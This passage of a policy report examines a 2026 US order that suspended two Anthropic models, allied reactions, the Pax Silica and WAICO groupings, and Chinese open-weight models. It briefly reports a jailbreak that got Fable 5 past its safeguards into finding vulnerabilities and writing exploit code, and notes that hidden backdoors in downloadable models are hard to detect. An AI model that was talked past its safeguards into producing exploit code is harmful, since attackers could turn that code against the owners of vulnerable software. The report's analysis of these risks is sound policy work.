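If the act becomes law, partners will care a great deal about which method the Commerce Department picks. Inspections are intrusive, but a host government can send its own officials along to see everything the Americans see. A location signal is less disruptive day to day, but it runs on software that an American company controls and can update from abroad. A partner that accepts the signal could reasonably ask for a written promise that no update will let the supplier switch the chips off, and for the right to have its own engineers verify this.

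## The June 2026 suspension of two American models

A government that worries about a hidden off switch in its chips faces a more obvious one when it uses a closed model over the internet, because the company can cut off access. In June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led the American company Anthropic to suspend every customer's access to its two newest models for 18 days. The suspension is the closest thing so far to a natural experiment on what happens when customers lose access they expected to keep, though it is a messy one.

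### From release to restoration

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. They were to use it to repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar, under a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June Anthropic released two new models built on the same underlying system, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5, which blocks requests that look like hacking, went on general sale.

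Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that Lutnick told the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if it didn't. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees.

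Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. It called the order a misunderstanding and apologised to customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. Its older models kept running.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to an approved list of American organisations and to its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign organisations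 waited longer for Mythos 5. Although it no longer needed a licence, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government about extending access to its international partners.

### Why the government acted

In his letter, Lutnick cited laws on technology that foreign military intelligence services could use, but did not explain what the danger was. Anthropic later said that researchers at Amazon, one of its investors, had found a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model into identifying several software vulnerabilities and writing code that showed how to exploit one of them.

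Officials also blamed the company's attitude. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

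There is a good case for acting quickly on a fault like this. If the Commerce Department had announced that it would restrict Fable 5 in 30 days, anyone who knew the bypass would have had 30 days to use it, and nobody can take back what an attacker has learned about a bank's software. Officials could not be sure at first how far the bypass went. If a serious attack would do a thousand times as much harm as an 18-day suspension, suspending the model is worthwhile when the chance that it prevents such an attack is greater than one in a thousand.

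It is less clear whether the suspension prevented anything. Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. If so, the suspension denied attackers very little. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, for much the same reason. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre, which Kessler said assesses such risks for the department, found both the original and the improved safeguards extraordinarily strong.

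The order was also an odd response to a jailbreak, which works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. As written, it would have let Americans keep using Fable 5. It makes more sense as a measure against foreign intelligence services, but then it is hard to see why it covered Canadian hospitals. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) concludes that the public record gave the department a factual basis for fearing foreign military use, but that requiring a licence for every foreigner on those grounds was unprecedented.

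In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, Matthew Ferren, who used to work on cyber strategy at the Defense Department, objects that defenders lost the tools too. He cites estimates from June that the best Chinese models were three to eight months behind the best American ones, which gave American and allied organisations that long to repair their software. A defender who went without Mythos 5 for all 18 days lost between 7 and 20 percent of that time.

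Some people suspected that the suspension was really aimed at Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Fortune (2026) reports that President Trump had called it an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company". This hostility may have made officials less patient. But two weeks later the administration also asked OpenAI, with which it was on better terms, to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. This suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general, although Anthropic had received an order rather than a request.

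### A private letter with worldwide effect

BIS calls this kind of order an "is informed" letter. The agency uses it to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for something the general rules allow. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said that these letters do not need their approval and that this one had no interagency review. British or Japanese diplomats had nobody to lobby before the order took effect, unlike Indian diplomats in the Tarapur dispute.

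The letter depended on two new legal claims. One was that a model is itself an item that export law can control, and the other was that letting a foreigner use the model over the internet counts as exporting it. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Mayer Brown's lawyers found those opinions still on the BIS website. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

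Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the second claim in detail. Handing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but not its weights or source code. The Commerce Department could reply that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to an enormous number of questions. The essay finds this unconvincing because engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program too, yet the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner the program as this kind of export.

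Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The Commerce Department withdrew the order a week later, so the case may never settle the legal question. The order's weak legal basis gave foreign buyers little protection, because the company subject to it complied within hours and a court would have taken far longer to rule.

### What allies said and asked for

The European Commission responded within two days. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called Europe an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*). The Commission had made the same argument against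 the AI Diffusion Rule seventeen months earlier.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in Ireland on 14 June, on his way to a G7 summit, that "nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," but that Canada would be doing something wrong if it did not learn to diversify. Some later accounts made his remarks sound harsher than they were. Gillies and Ma (2026), in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, note that he tied the lesson to his existing aim of doubling Canada's exports to countries other than the United States.

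In France and the Netherlands, politicians who agree on little else called for AI sovereignty. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) mentions Gabriel Attal, who was running for president as the candidate of Emmanuel Macron's party, and Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders, who lead far-right parties. French leaders also urged their government to support Mistral more quickly. None of the three politicians had to give up anything to demand independence from Washington.

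The British prime minister's office asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). British government testers had helped Anthropic examine Fable 5's safeguards before its release, so Britain was probably better placed than any other ally to judge the evidence, but this didn't help it get an exemption.

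At the G7 summit in Evian, France, several governments discussed with Lutnick a plan to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. GMA News' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*, a Reuters report, quotes diplomats as saying that the partners could be countries or companies. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said the technology's potential should be available to all countries, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). The heads of the leading American AI companies joined the leaders for a working session, the first of its kind at a G7 summit, according to the G7 Research Group. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models* describes the plan as "an idea floated over dinner", and the governments reached no agreement.

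Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, then went to Washington in late June to sign the EU up to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. His main request was guaranteed access to American chips and models, but he went home without even an informal promise, according to *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026). France had received informal assurances that members would not have to copy American chip controls, so the US government was willing to reassure Europeans about some things, but not about its own power to withhold technology.

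On 1 July Regnier said the EU still hoped to get Mythos through Project Glasswing and could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. EU officials were in Washington to plan a regular dialogue on technology, but he said European legislation was "not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help design the controls "rather than having something that gets imposed".

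### Did anyone change what they bought?

The reactions in June and July were mostly speeches, requests and plans for further talks. Laws and budgets take longer than 18 days to pass, so their absence in the first weeks proves little. By October the EU and Canada were preparing a partnership that Reiners describes as partly an effort to explore alternatives to American AI, though even before June both had been looking for ways to depend less on the United States.

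Days after the shutdown, the Beijing company Zhipu released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model close to the best American ones, and Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 48 percent, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026). Investors may have expected foreigners to switch to Chinese models, or they may simply have liked the new model. The rise in share price doesn't show that any ministry or company signed a contract.

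The ifo Institute's July survey cannot show whether German firms changed their behavior. Because American customers lost the models too, researchers with billing data could run a better test by comparing what share of their AI spending foreign and American customers moved to non-American suppliers between May and September. If foreign customers moved 8 percent and Americans 3 percent, the 3 percent would roughly measure annoyance with an unreliable service, and the other 5 points might reflect fear of the US government. The researchers would still have to rule out other causes that affected foreigners more, such as the American trade disputes of the same months.

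Keohane's and Tomz's accounts of reputation would predict that a cut-off worries bystanders. The episode is a poor test of this because the order applied to every foreign country at once, so no government was a bystander. The closest substitutes are foreign customers who used only OpenAI or Google models and lost nothing on 12 June. Two weeks later the administration intervened in OpenAI's release as well.

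The suspension was also a mild shock. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few customers can have built anything important around it, and customers could go back to the model they had used the week before. Some foreign organisations may have relied on Mythos for longer, but accounts of who had access conflict. Reuters reported that Anthropic had already given it to organisations in more than 15 countries, while Axios described this as a plan. The Next Web's article on the EU talks says both that the EU's cyber-security agency was negotiating for access and that it lost access.

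### What the suspension did to American credibility

Ferren argued on 22 June that the "erratic approach" was undermining the credibility of American AI abroad. If the United States wants other countries to adopt its technology and give up China's, he wrote, they must be able to trust it. He blamed Anthropic as well as the government. The day before the order, the company had apologised for secretly limiting Fable 5's answers to users it suspected of trying to copy the model. Buyers therefore had reason to fear interference from both Washington and the supplier.

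*The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) compares the episode with Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks, which revealed American surveillance of international email. Cameron Kerry, who was acting secretary of commerce at the time, recalls that President Obama reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to them, which alarmed everyone else. The June order made the same distinction between citizens and foreigners. The Obama administration later declassified documents and added safeguards for foreigners, but the EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States.

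That comparison supports Kerry's claim that distrust lasts, but it also suggests that distrust may have little effect on what customers buy. European governments complained and courts intervened after Snowden's disclosures, yet thirteen years later nearly nine in ten German firms in the ifo survey still used American technology.

Nick Reiners, writing in October for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, thinks Europeans misread the shutdown. He calls it a "kneejerk response" to a supposed jailbreak, made with the only tool the administration had. If the White House wanted to coerce allies, he argues, it could do so with less harm to some of America's most profitable companies. He is probably right about June. An administration trying to coerce allies would normally have made a demand, and there is no sign that this one asked Europe or Canada for anything in return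 for the models.

Foreign buyers still had something to learn from the suspension, because an accidental cut-off interrupts the service just as a deliberate one does. The motive matters mainly for predicting the next cut-off and choosing a fallback. If the danger is a hurried reaction to a fault in a new model, a second American model is a good fallback, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both remained available in Europe in June. If the danger is coercion, the US government could cut those off too, and only a model from another country or a copy on the buyer's own machines would help. Carney's advice never to have just one option applies to both dangers. The French politicians who wanted more money for Mistral were preparing for coercion, though the June suspension gave them less reason to expect it.

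The earlier example of reliable and unreliable suppliers helps to show who should have changed their minds. A reliable supplier cut the buyer off with a chance of 0.05 and an unreliable one with a chance of 0.5. Take a trusting buyer who puts the chance that the supplier is reliable at 90 percent. Its estimate of *p*, the chance of a cut-off, is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095,

which is just low enough to rely on the supplier alone. After one cut-off, the chance that the supplier is unreliable rises from 10 percent to

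(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ 0.095 ≈ 53 percent,

and *p* rises to about 0.29. This buyer should now pay for a fallback. A wary buyer, who started out thinking that reliable and unreliable were equally likely, goes from a *p* of 0.275 to about 0.46. It should have been hedging before, and it should go on hedging.

So a cut-off would change the behaviour of trusting partners most. Much of Europe was already wary. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* describes a push to depend less on American technology that was well under way by the summit, and by Kerry's count 46 countries were putting public money into some 135 sovereign AI projects in 2026. A minister who announced another such project in July might well have done so without the suspension. Countries that had few such plans in May and started them by September would be better evidence of the suspension's effect.

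These figures are calculated as if the June suspension were a full cut-off by a supplier whose reliability the buyer is trying to judge. If a perfectly reliable government would have reacted to the Amazon report in the same way, the suspension should not have lowered the buyer's trust in the United States. Reiners's argument gives some support to this view. Ferren and Kerry could answer that a reliable government would at least have called its allies first.

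The EU joined Pax Silica that same month after asking for guaranteed access and failing to get it, so its decision was not necessarily a sign of confidence. A buyer that expects to gain from cooperation but still wants a fallback would behave the same way. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments were concluding they would work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells to governments looking for alternatives, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but the EU's conduct fits his description.

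### What a guarantee would have to cover

Reiners recommends that the United States guarantee Europeans access to its AI technology. European researchers disagree about whether Europe should seek such a guarantee. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that some want huge joint investment in European AI, while others think Europe cannot catch up and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. A guarantee would cost far less than building a European rival to Anthropic, but it would be useful only if the United States honored it in a crisis.

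No American government would sign such an agreement without an exception for emergencies, and the June 2026 suspension is a useful test of how to word it. A general exception for national security would have let the Commerce Department send the same letter. A narrower exception might cover only the faulty model, require the United States to give its reasons to the partner's security agency within a few days, and expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it. The 18-day suspension would still have been within the rules, but British officials could have examined the Amazon report, and customers would have known when to expect an answer.

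The June suspension also complicates the idea, raised by the chip agreements, of giving partners long notice when American policy changes and stopping supply at once only when a partner breaks the terms. The reason in June was a suspected fault in the product, with no breach by a partner and no real change in American policy. Partners could reasonably accept immediate suspension over a suspected fault if the supplier had to restore service once it had repaired the fault. Anthropic repaired this one with a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases.

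A trusted-partner scheme would protect fewer people, because governments, banks and power companies might get on the list but a small firm in Lyon would not. It would at least be practical. Anthropic could not sort millions of users by nationality, but on 26 June it could restore service to a list of named organisations. Lutnick could rewrite that list whenever he liked, which would be the main weakness of a foreign scheme modelled on it. A partner would want a fixed term and removal only for misconduct.

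To end the dispute, Anthropic made new commitments to the US government, offering earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster reports of jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing. Foreign customers received only restored access to the models and an apology.

### Who may use American models now

As of early December 2026, no published American rule appears to require a licence for ordinary foreign use of a closed model over the internet. The Commerce Department withdrew the June requirement without renouncing the legal claims behind it, and BIS can send another letter at any time.

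| Measure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| June licence requirement | Foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Withdrawn on 30 June |
| "Is informed" letters | Whatever BIS tells a particular company | Available without notice to customers or allies |
| Review framework under the June executive order | The most capable new models, before release | Finished in August, unpublished as of October |
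| Diffusion rule's control on model weights | Transfers of the weights themselves | Never enforced, formally repealed in November |
| November rule on data centres | Chips abroad that supply compute to Chinese and certain other companies | In force |

In its November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence for the chips but not for using them remotely. A ministry in Madrid that sends questions to a model running in Virginia receives no chips, so the rule does not apply to it.

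The review framework matters more for new models. President Trump's order of 2 June invited developers to give the government access up to 30 days before release and to work with officials on choosing "trusted partners" for early access. It also disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because every company has seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner, a critic of the administration, concedes that the June action may have been legitimate. Kessler's testimony to Congress gives some support to Conner's view of the framework. He said companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model if they don't follow the order's procedure.

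The procedure can delay foreign customers' access to new models, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI limited the model's release on 26 June at the government's request, and officials cleared a wide release on 8 July. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun deciding which companies and other organizations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

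A foreign government cannot look up whether it qualifies as a trusted partner or how to become one. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments. A Canadian official who buys access to an American model, for example, cannot read the rules under which the US government may delay the next version.

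## Which offers governments have accepted: American, Chinese or both

Foreign governments kept joining American arrangements during the suspension. At a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, while nobody could use Fable 5, the EU, Germany, Kazakhstan and seven other newcomers signed up to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. Three weeks later Kazakhstan helped to found a rival organisation in Shanghai. Such choices should be better evidence of what governments believe than speeches or surveys, because a government that picks an unreliable supplier bears the consequences. The evidence is weaker when a government gives up very little by choosing, as with some of these signatures.

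### Pax Silica and its declarations

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure what AI depends on, including minerals, energy, chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists the first seven signatories of the Pax Silica declaration as the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026) reports that Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, told the June summit that advanced chips and AI infrastructure must stay in the hands of trusted partners.

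*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that the declaration is not binding. The money behind it is also modest. In July the State Department invited bids for about three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The projects will build a system to certify the origin of chips and minerals so that shipments move faster, and Panama's ports and customs service will try it first. If it works, the supplier will have less reason to fear diversion, and honest buyers will get faster deliveries, a benefit few other checks on chips offer them.

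The second text dates from the June summit. Its official name is the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, though officials and reporters have used several others. Thirty-five countries, including the United States, signed it. They committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A government could reconcile this commitment with almost any law it wanted to pass.

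On 15 November ten governments signed a third text, the San Francisco Declaration. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom (Alsaidi, *U.S., nine partners sign deal to secure AI technology supply chains*, 2026). The declaration sets out a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure need protecting, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). It provides for five working groups, on innovation policy, the use of advanced AI in key industries, supply-chain coordination, supply-chain security centres, and wider security and resilience. Neither account mentions a duty to buy American technology, a promise by the United States to keep supplying it, or a penalty for ignoring the declaration.

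Membership of Pax Silica does not guarantee access to advanced chips without a licence. Singapore had belonged to the group from the beginning, but the day after it signed in San Francisco, the Commerce Department issued the rule on data centres that put Singapore among five countries whose buyers now need licences for those chips. The State Department runs the group and the Commerce Department runs the licensing, so one can treat a government as a trusted partner while the other treats it as a diversion risk.

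In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports that critics have called Pax Silica unfocused and centred on the United States, and have complained that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean still thinks it is better placed than similar groupings. It brings together officials from chipmaking, mineral-producing and chip-buying countries. But a buyer cannot learn from any of the three texts whether deliveries will continue next year.

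### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more had signed by the end of the month. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all 37, which include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa. Most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO had 38 founding members.

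WAICO is a more formal body than Pax Silica. Its founding agreement sets up a council to make decisions and a secretariat in Shanghai to carry them out, and any state may join. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source AI. WAICO is also supposed to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it. The published summaries describe no duty on members to buy Chinese technology or avoid American technology.

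It is still unclear what WAICO members will get. President Xi Jinping has promised developing countries training and seminars, regional cooperation centres and an AI weather-warning system. Veronika Blablová, a contributor to CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks WAICO mostly brings together work that China already does with individual countries. She adds that outsiders know little about how it will operate or who will pay for it.

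The promise of training nonetheless matches what governments say they want. Tanner and colleagues report that the organisers of a UN meeting on AI in July collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, and that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first.

Russia, Iran, Cuba, Belarus and Myanmar joined WAICO, but they could hardly expect American chips under any recent rules, so their membership doesn't show how they would choose between American and Chinese offers. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia and South Africa, which are also members, had more of a choice. Governments also sent officials of different ranks to sign. Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs to the ceremony in July, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Fudan University's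 *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that the acting head of Vietnam's embassy in Beijing signed two weeks later. Vietnam may have been less keen, or its ministers may have been busy.

Membership in WAICO could limit governments' choices later. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, argues in the CEIAS collection that institutions gain influence by training officials and setting technical standards, and that China will use WAICO to make its own approach to AI governance seem normal. A ministry whose staff trained on Chinese systems and whose procurement rules follow Chinese standards would find it harder to change supplier. This would take years, and the agreement would not have to require it.

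### The letter about choosing sides

In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft letter in which the State Department told signatories of the June statement that they could not belong to both camps (Stanciuc 2026, *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*). "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," officials wrote, and they called signing the Pax Silica Declaration "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". Under the draft, a country that also joined the Chinese initiative would lose its place and its access to joint AI investments. Kazakhstan was then the only country in both.

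An American official told Reuters that a country could hardly present itself as a trusted partner while joining an initiative "designed by China to advance a competing vision for AI". The concern is reasonable if members will share sensitive information about chips or security. But American officials were asking partners to treat a non-binding declaration as a commitment, while the United States accepted no obligation to supply them in return.

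It is unclear whether the State Department sent the letter. If it did, the letter had little visible effect by November, when WAICO had one more member than in the summer. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, but neither did the EU or most other members of Pax Silica, so its absence isn't evidence that it was punished.

The ultimatum might also have hurt hedging governments less than American officials hoped. As the earlier example showed, a buyer with moderate fears of a cut-off needs a fallback before it will rely on American technology. WAICO offers little as a fallback. The useful one is a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download without joining an organization.

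### How much a signature reveals

A simple calculation shows why a cheap signature is poor evidence of trust. Suppose a pact would be worth 50 to a government if the organiser delivers what it has promised, and nothing if it doesn't. Signing costs 1, mostly in officials' time. If *q* is the government's estimate of the chance of delivery, it should sign when

50*q* > 1,

that is, when *q* is above 0.02. Anyone who sees the signature learns only that the government gives the organiser more than one chance in fifty.

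If the organiser insists that members stay out of a rival group worth 20 to them, the government gives up 21 by signing and should sign only when *q* is above 0.42. An exclusive pact like the one in the draft letter would therefore attract fewer members, but each signature would be much better evidence of confidence.

Pressure spoils this. If the organiser can make refusal cost 15, perhaps by delaying chip licences, the government compares signing with a loss of 15 instead of with zero. It signs when

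50*q* − 21 > −15,

or *q* > 0.12. A larger prize lowers the threshold too. So does a lack of alternatives, since a government that would get nothing from the rival group gives up nothing by staying out of it. An outsider who doesn't know which of these applies can't work back from the signature to the trust.

Malaysia, for example, joined WAICO in July and in December accepted the American condition on chips made there. Its government could have made both decisions whether it trusted Washington, Beijing, both or neither.

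### Five governments compared

| Government | Pax Silica Declaration | San Francisco Declaration | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Signed | Signed | Not among the 37 members SESEC lists |
| European Union | Signed, June 2026 | Did not sign | No EU country among the 37 |
| India | Signed, February 2026 | Signed | Not among the 37 |
| Kazakhstan | Signed, June 2026 | Did not sign | Signed, July 2026 |
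| Kenya | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed, July 2026 |

**The United Arab Emirates** has committed itself furthest to the American side. It has promised to match its own data centres with investment in American ones, and its main AI company, G42, plans to become American. These steps are expensive and hard to reverse, so they are much better evidence than a declaration would be that the Emirati government expects the arrangement to last, or at least long enough to be profitable.

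The UAE's stated reasons are more guarded. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios in *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* that the country wanted "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners", and that it was "too early to tell" how decisions like the June suspension would affect the spread of American technology. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* attributes the country's signature on the June statement to its commitment to a "trusted and inclusive global AI ecosystem", a reason general enough to justify joining almost any initiative.

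The UAE's main fallback is its own software. A research institute in Abu Dhabi has published open-weight models, called Falcon, since 2023. Ministries could use them to continue some work if American companies withdrew, though the models would still run on American chips.

The UAE also had less choice than its wealth suggests. China had no advanced chips to spare for a cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi. The UAE also depends on the United States for its defence, which gives it reasons to buy American technology that have little to do with Nvidia's delivery record. In June Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, praised the "courage" the Emiratis had shown in a "trying time", according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). He probably meant the war with Iran.

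**The European Union** joined Pax Silica but kept its own rules and its plans for alternatives. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) cites stronger silicon supply chains, better coordination among trusted partners and new opportunities for European business as reasons for joining. Unlike the others, the EU has ASML, the Dutch company whose lithography machines every producer of the most advanced chips needs, and the Netherlands signed alongside the EU. Washington therefore had its own reason to want the EU in the group, which may be why the Europeans could join while refusing to negotiate over their legislation.

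**India** seems to have joined partly because it feared being left out. It was not among the signatories or participants in December 2025, and Bhandari (2026) recalls worry in India that the country had missed its chance. Lokmat Times reports that India's foreign minister attended an American meeting on critical minerals in early February. India signed the declaration later that month, on the last day of its AI summit in New Delhi, which was sooner than Bhandari had expected.

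India also stayed out of WAICO, although the other four early members of the BRICS group (Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa) joined. India's rivalry with China is enough to explain that, even if India has no great confidence in the United States. After the United States stopped supplying fuel to Tarapur, India demanded fuel reserves and the right to take corrective measures before it would sign another nuclear agreement. It did not get such firm terms in Pax Silica, and may not have asked for them. It had less need for them there, because a non-binding declaration doesn't make Indian power stations or ministries depend on anyone. The terms India demands when it next buys a large number of chips will be a better test of its trust.

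**Kazakhstan** is the clearest case of a government hedging between the two. It signed the American declaration in late June and sent a deputy prime minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, to sign the Chinese agreement on 16 July. Its government evidently expected that it could join the Chinese group without losing its place in the American one, or that it could bear the loss. Stanciuc points to its critical minerals, which both sides want. Kazakhstan also borders Russia and China and has to send much of its trade through them, so aligning only with the United States would be risky whatever it thought of American promises. It could join both groups because neither required it to give anything up. The draft letter would have changed that, and Kazakhstan's reply to a real ultimatum would be more informative than its two signatures.

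**Kenya** already used Chinese infrastructure when it joined WAICO. At Konza, a new technology city outside Nairobi, Chinese loans paid for a national data centre that Huawei built, along with traffic and public-safety systems. Huawei has also trained local staff to run them, Omaar explains in *The Hard Part Won't Be Exporting US AI*. Omaar's account suggests that Kenya chose a supplier that provided both finance and training. The American alternative relied more on loan guarantees and insurance, which leave much of the commercial risk with the company. Kenyan officials could have preferred the Chinese offer because it came with finance, even if they had considerable doubts about Chinese promises.

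Kenya remains open to the West. France invited it to the G7 summit in June as a partner country, and Kenyans told Pew they trusted both the United States and China to regulate AI. Kenya already had a commercial tie with China, and joining WAICO added a formal one, so its membership is weak evidence of a new preference.

### What open-weight models offer

Chinese companies offer models that a ministry can run on its own machines. Nobody can take such a model back, so the ministry doesn't have to rely on a promise that it won't be cut off. Its data can also stay in the country. These advantages were easy to explain during the June suspension.

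Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US secretary of commerce, said that much of the world would now "likely, at least on the margin," prefer Chinese open-weight models to the best American ones, Axios reports. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis who also wrote for the CEIAS collection, thinks price matters more. She argues that buyers in many developing countries care more about cost and access than about small gains on a benchmark. Both may be right, and adoption figures alone don't show whether buyers choose Chinese models because they fear Washington or because they are short of money.

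An open-weight model leaves several other worries in place.

Security is one concern with downloadable Chinese models. Blablová notes that, according to some studies, certain leading Chinese models are easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones. An attacker can download the same model a government uses and practise on it in private. When somebody finds a flaw, the developer can't repair copies that other people hold, so each ministry has to install any fix itself. The developer or somebody else could also have deliberately hidden a weakness in the model, and testers have no reliable way to find one. Keeping the model off the internet limits the damage but also reduces what the model can do.

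Buyers also have to consider political bias in a model's answers. Chinese regulations require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and developers train their models accordingly. A ministry in Nairobi may not mind evasive answers about Tiananmen Square, but it would object if a model summarised a border dispute or a Chinese loan contract in Beijing's favour. A buyer can retrain an open model, unlike a closed one, but only if it notices the problem and has the engineers to fix it.

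The next version of a model is the hardest to count on, because no developer is obliged to publish it. García Herrero points out that companies can't charge much for models anyone may copy, and that competition in China keeps reducing their profits. Some may run out of money or stop giving their best models away.

There are early signs of tighter terms. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) reports that Moonshot requires companies that serve its Kimi K3 model and sell more than $20 million a year to negotiate with it. This requirement would not affect a small ministry, but it might affect the national cloud company that hosts the model for every ministry.

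### Chinese models on American chips

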